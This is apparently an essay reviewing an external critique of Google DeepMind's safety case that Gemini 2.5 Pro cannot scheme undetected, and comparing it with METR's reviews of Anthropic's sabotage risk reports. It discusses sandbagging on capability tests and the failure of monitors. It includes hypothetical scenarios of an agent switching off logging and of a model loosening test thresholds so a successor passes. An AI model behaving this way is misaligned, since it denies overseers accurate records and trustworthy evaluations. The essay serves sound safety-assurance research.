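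They also object that DeepMind relies almost entirely on one kind of evidence. Safety engineers usually combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience, reasons for the design, checks on the development process and independent assessment. Under the formula for a second piece of evidence, another failure adds little once a model has failed several behavioural tests, because it is already expected. A different method can add more because it might have exposed an ability that the tests missed. Some of the traditional methods will be hard to apply to a language model because nobody specified its workings in advance. Operating experience is easier to get, since a company can study the records of its own staff using the model.

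### The limits of black-box testing

The reviewers' broadest argument is that black-box tests, which examine only a system's inputs and outputs, cannot provide enough assurance when failure could cause severe harm. They write that systems with this potential for harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, citing Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) among other work.

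If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability that it survives n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring this probability down to 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials. For a rate of one in a billion, that is about three billion trials. In their paper on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby accept even odds instead of 95% confidence and still arrive at about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years.

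Like Bloomfield, Butler and Finelli at NASA found long ago, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability through probabilistic testing is acknowledged even in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends such testing.

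Aircraft can still fly because their makers know a lot about the software before they test it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. The engineers also need assurance only for the first few months of service, because after that they can learn from experience. Together, these two points might reduce the testing needed to around 10,000 hours. But the initial confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large language model.

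The aviation target does not suit DeepMind's case. It is based on the number of flights that all aircraft of one type will make, about 100 million to a billion, and the length of an average flight. Neither DeepMind nor the reviewers say what would count as one trial of a model working inside a company, or how many trials a year of use would contain. The tests would also be insufficient for a looser target. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a target of one in ten million per year, and showing with 95% confidence from observation alone that a model meets it would take about 30 million years of incident-free deployment.

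More importantly, DeepMind claims that the model lacks an ability, and it can take far fewer trials to establish that than to estimate how often a capable model will fail. If a man tries his hardest three times to lift a piano and can't move it, it's reasonable to conclude that he won't lift it tomorrow, provided the piano is no lighter and nobody helps him. DeepMind's conclusion similarly depends on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging in the tests and on how much memory, tools and staff might help it in deployment. DeepMind could make real progress on both questions without approaching a billion trials, so the reviewers' specific criticisms of the tests are more persuasive than their appeal to aviation.

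The scores also describe only the model that DeepMind tested. The reviewers point out that developers are working to improve planning, creativity and the ability to model what other people think, because these make a product more useful, but that these abilities also contribute to stealth. They add that a sufficiently stealthy model will "by definition" defeat tests of stealth, but this doesn't follow, because a stealthier model that tried its best would score higher and so reveal its ability. The tests fail when a model has both the ability and a reason to hide it, and DeepMind's results cannot show how close a later Gemini model is to meeting both conditions.

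## What the published case left out, and the response

DeepMind barely describes the system it declares safe, so better tests alone would not make its safety case usable. The top-level claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y", but DeepMind never says precisely what Y is. Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the missing information themselves, and most of their advice to developers lists the information they would have liked to receive.

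### The system behind the claim

The reviewers ask developers to state which decision a safety case supports. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used this one to decide on a release, and they listed fourteen possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. A reviewer needs to know the purpose to decide how much proof to demand.

They also ask what the claim covers. It could be the bare model, the model with the software that lets it act as an agent, or the whole arrangement including the people around it. Their own model of an internal deployment has eleven components:

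| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| People | The developer who sets the task; the reviewer who can approve or block the work |
| Orchestration | The agent software; the assembly of prompts and context; the memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logs; incident response |

An invented example shows why the other ten components matter. An engineer asks a Gemini agent to speed up a software build. The prompt includes internal documentation, and the memory supplies notes from last week's work on the same servers. The language model proposes switching off a logging step to save time. The access rules permit the change, the tool gateway carries it out, and the monitor doesn't flag it because it looks like routine maintenance. The reviewer sees a faster build and approves. The company has lost part of its record of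 what its agents do, even though the model deceived nobody.

DeepMind tested the language model, so its results could not reveal this kind of weakness. To rule it out, DeepMind would have to specify what the memory stores, what the monitor checks for and who gets an alert when logging stops. It would also have to say whether the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, because if they share a model, both might miss the same things.

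The reviewers accept that nobody can fully explain what happens inside a language model. They ask only that a system model show where the agent's knowledge of its deployment might come from, where it plans, and how its goals arise and change. But researchers do not yet know how to meet the request about goals.

DeepMind says the case concerns internal deployment, which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google. The reviewers point out that Google has about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users, so a faulty change to Android could do far more damage than one to research code. Even if only DeepMind's staff use the model, weak barriers between their systems and the rest of Google could let a problem spread. The reviewers therefore ask which teams have access, what tools and autonomy the model gets, and how well the company isolates it. They also ask how many copies are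 running, because many agents with narrow permissions might together reach most of a network.

According to the reviewers, DeepMind extends its case to "immediate successors" within four months but sets no measurable conditions under which the case would lapse. A time limit alone is a crude safeguard, because a new tool or a wider rollout could invalidate the case within a week, while an unchanged model in an unchanged setting might remain safe for much longer. The reviewers ask developers to list the events that would trigger a reassessment, such as a model update or a jump in test scores, and to collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses in the meantime.

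### Hazards, targets and criticality

DeepMind described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers called this a useful start but expected a hazard log, a structured record of what could go wrong, why, and how bad it would be.

One of their own scenarios could serve as a log entry. An engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live service, and the agent changes how they route traffic. The automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Demand then shifts, and Google Cloud fails for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The entry would record the excessive permissions and inadequate review as causes, and rate the severity of the outage. The developer would then set a maximum tolerable probability for such an outage, choose safeguards, test them against that target and report the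 remaining risk. DeepMind's paper has no such targets, does not link its tests to safety requirements and gives no estimate of remaining risk.

These numbers would be harder to supply than the reviewers suggest. They declined to publish probabilities for their own judgements, and their definition of severe harm includes no tolerable rate. Asking more of DeepMind is still reasonable, because it knows its systems and bears the burden of proof. But inventing a probability of scheming would be worse than admitting that nobody can estimate it. A developer could begin with something it can measure, such as how many deliberately planted harmful changes its staff catch.

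How much evidence a developer needs depends on criticality, which the reviewers judge from the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it, and the ability to control it. They give severity the highest rating. They consider exposure substantial even if only DeepMind uses the model, because DeepMind builds frontier AI. They think control is uncertain, since scheming is covert by definition and human oversight is fallible. They therefore classify the case as highly critical.

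They compare this with the strictest classifications in car and aircraft safety. In ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a hazard gets the top grade, D, only if it scores worst on severity, exposure and controllability. One step down on any of the three lowers the grade to C, which is still demanding. By analogy, better oversight or a narrower meaning of "internal" might lower the criticality of DeepMind's case somewhat without making it low. A high grade means that the developer needs strong evidence before relying on the claim that the harm won't happen, not that the harm is likely.

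### Assurance beyond the product

The reviewers' third counter-case is that product tests cannot justify deployment unless the developer also provides assurance about its processes and organisation. They describe four ways a case based only on the product could fail.

The most convincing criticism is about change control. Developers update frontier models between major releases, and a test result for one version does not automatically apply to the next. DeepMind could largely deal with this by recording the exact version it tested and repeating the relevant tests after each change.

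The second concerns the test software, which might contain errors or which the model under test could tamper with. The reviewers imagine a model that helps maintain this software and slightly loosens a scoring threshold so that a more dangerous successor passes. A model would need some of the abilities in dispute to do this deliberately, but an ordinary bug could have the same effect. An independent check of the software would help in either case.

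The third is that commercial pressure might override safety judgements. DeepMind acknowledges in its paper that economic incentives could weaken oversight, but describes no one with the authority to resist them. In February 2025, three months before the safety case appeared, Google DeepMind (2025) had already announced that a corporate governance body would review safety cases for critical capabilities, and that general release would require its approval. The safety case could have explained whether that body had any authority over internal use.

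The fourth concerns safety culture and the competence of the staff who run the tests. The reviewers' argument is weaker here. DeepMind itself noticed, and told its readers, that its human results need "a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers cite these admissions as problems a competent process should have caught before anyone used the results. They would have had less to criticise if DeepMind had been less candid, which fits badly with their own call for a no-blame culture.

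### The known defeaters

DeepMind had already noted ten of the reviewers' twenty defeaters, five about the threshold for stealth or the strength of oversight and five about the tests. Of the ten that the reviewers added, three concern the tests and seven concern the framing of the argument: the breadth of the top-level claim, its either-or structure or the support for premise 1.

The totals are only a rough guide. They count the doubt about sandbagging and poor elicitation (failure to draw out a model's full ability) twice, once for stealth and once for awareness. The reviewers also count the arbitrary pass mark for the awareness tests as their own discovery, although DeepMind seems to have conceded it by calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

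DeepMind and Barrett's team disagree more about what these defeaters imply than about whether they exist. DeepMind called its own defeaters important but still expected its case to hold for the near future. Barrett and colleagues infer that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, and object that it did not estimate them or explain why they are acceptable.

Barrett's review is inconsistent about what a developer must do. It says in one place that a completed safety case "should have no defeaters", but elsewhere it allows doubts to remain if the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted the risks. The second rule is closer to Assurance 2.0 and more realistic, since it is hard to see how any AI developer could meet the first. Under the second rule, DeepMind's mistake was to identify its doubts without arguing that they were tolerable.

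### Research paper or deployment case

DeepMind's best reply would be that it published exploratory research and never offered the paper as grounds for releasing a model. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, supports this reply. It describes the capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. That version came out in September 2025, after the safety case, so it is imperfect evidence of what DeepMind intended earlier. But the company had called its approach to deceptive alignment "initial" in February, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) again described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in November.

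DeepMind's rules also may not have required a safety case for this model. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) said it conducts safety case reviews before external launches when a model reaches a relevant capability level. According to the reviewers, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that an experimental version had not reached even the alert threshold. The paper's form also suggests that it was research, since it lists named employees as authors, and "model X" and "deployment Y" read like blanks in a template.

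Other evidence suggests that DeepMind did rely on the safety case. The model card cites it, so DeepMind apparently saw it as relevant to the model's release. The framework makes external deployment depend on an acceptable assessment of capabilities. DeepMind also wrote that the case concerned an internal deployment and would hold into the near future, which would be odd if it were only an illustration. The reviewers found the sources ambiguous taken together and could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case.

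The research reading seems somewhat more likely. If it is right, DeepMind had no obligation to include a hazard log or a criticality analysis, and much of the review describes what a future deployment case would need. The objections to premise 1 and to the tests would still stand, because they concern whether the argument works. DeepMind still deserves some blame for the confusion, since a reader of the model card could easily take the cited paper as assurance about the product. The reviewers ask developers to label each case as a deployment justification, a sketch of a method or exploratory research. One sentence would have done that here and prevented the confusion, so this may be the easiest of their requests to meet.

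The reviewers recognise that public criticism may discourage developers from publishing safety cases. That risk is greater when reviewers hold a research paper to the standard for a deployment decision.

DeepMind had little known involvement in the review. Mary Phuong, first author on DeepMind's paper, clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. Web and arXiv searches in October 2026 found no public reply from DeepMind and no independent commentary on the review. The lack of a reply is not evidence that DeepMind accepts the criticisms.

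Google DeepMind dates version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to 17 April 2026, six days before the date on the review, so the update was not a response to the published review. The new version treats misalignment together with the risks of automated AI research. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also adds a governance section, a glossary and a set of earlier capability levels that trigger assessment before a risk becomes critical. These additions cover some of the same subjects as the review, but a company-wide policy cannot supply the missing details of one deployment.

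### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Barrett and colleagues think the closest work to theirs is a series of reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The series covers reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of sabotage. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in October 2025.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, shows what a developer's cooperation can add to a review. METR received the unredacted report on 11 February 2026 and asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, along with one that private correspondence had already resolved. A similar exchange with DeepMind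 might have resolved some of the objections to its case, but without one it is impossible to tell which.

Through its access, METR also learned of problems that an outsider could not have found. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward power-seeking, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. A basic human check of those environments largely reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment measuring how well the model could carry out hidden tasks. The faults meant that the model was probably less capable than reported, but they made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

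METR separately rates whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound, whether Anthropic has provided enough information, and whether METR agrees with the claim. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It objected, for example, that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show the limits of what the model could do by itself.

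The difference between a true conclusion and a well-supported one was even clearer in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. Barrett and his coauthors argue that DeepMind's case fails to justify its conclusion but, unlike METR, they do not assess whether the conclusion was nevertheless right and Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to use inside the company.

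METR gave up some independence in exchange for access. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction was to rephrase one minor issue, but METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. Barrett and colleagues used only public documents, which limited what they could learn.

Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a different kind of outside scrutiny for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Such cooperation remains largely voluntary, and a company that has accepted one review may not seek another. Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust authorised to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so.

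### Advice for later reviews

The external reviewers recommend several rounds of exchange between developer and reviewer. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early over the gaps they noticed at the start, and asked for the missing information before working through the details for weeks. They still recommend that a reviewer do some of the analysis independently before seeing the developer's version, to understand the system and avoid simply adopting the developer's view of it.

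They also want reviewers to have more access when the stakes are higher. Ideally, trusted reviewers could run their own tests, read records of the model's behaviour and observe the monitors in operation. Where that is impossible, the developer should provide sample logs, diagrams of the controls, examples of failures and evidence that the controls were running. If a developer must keep some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

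The reviewers recommend that a company, rather than its individual employees, be the author of any safety case that supports a deployment. The company takes responsibility for the release, and criticism is easier to give and receive when it is not aimed at named people. This practice would also have let readers of DeepMind's paper infer from the byline whether the company stood behind the claim.

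The reviewers have no solution to the problem of how long a review takes. Their single round took about four person-months of work, and they leave open whether a review could go faster and how many rounds it would need. METR completed its review of the Opus 4.6 report in about three weeks, with help from Anthropic's staff, but the model had already been in public use for weeks. DeepMind's case was meant to cover successor models for only four months, so a review with several slow rounds could still be running when the case expired.
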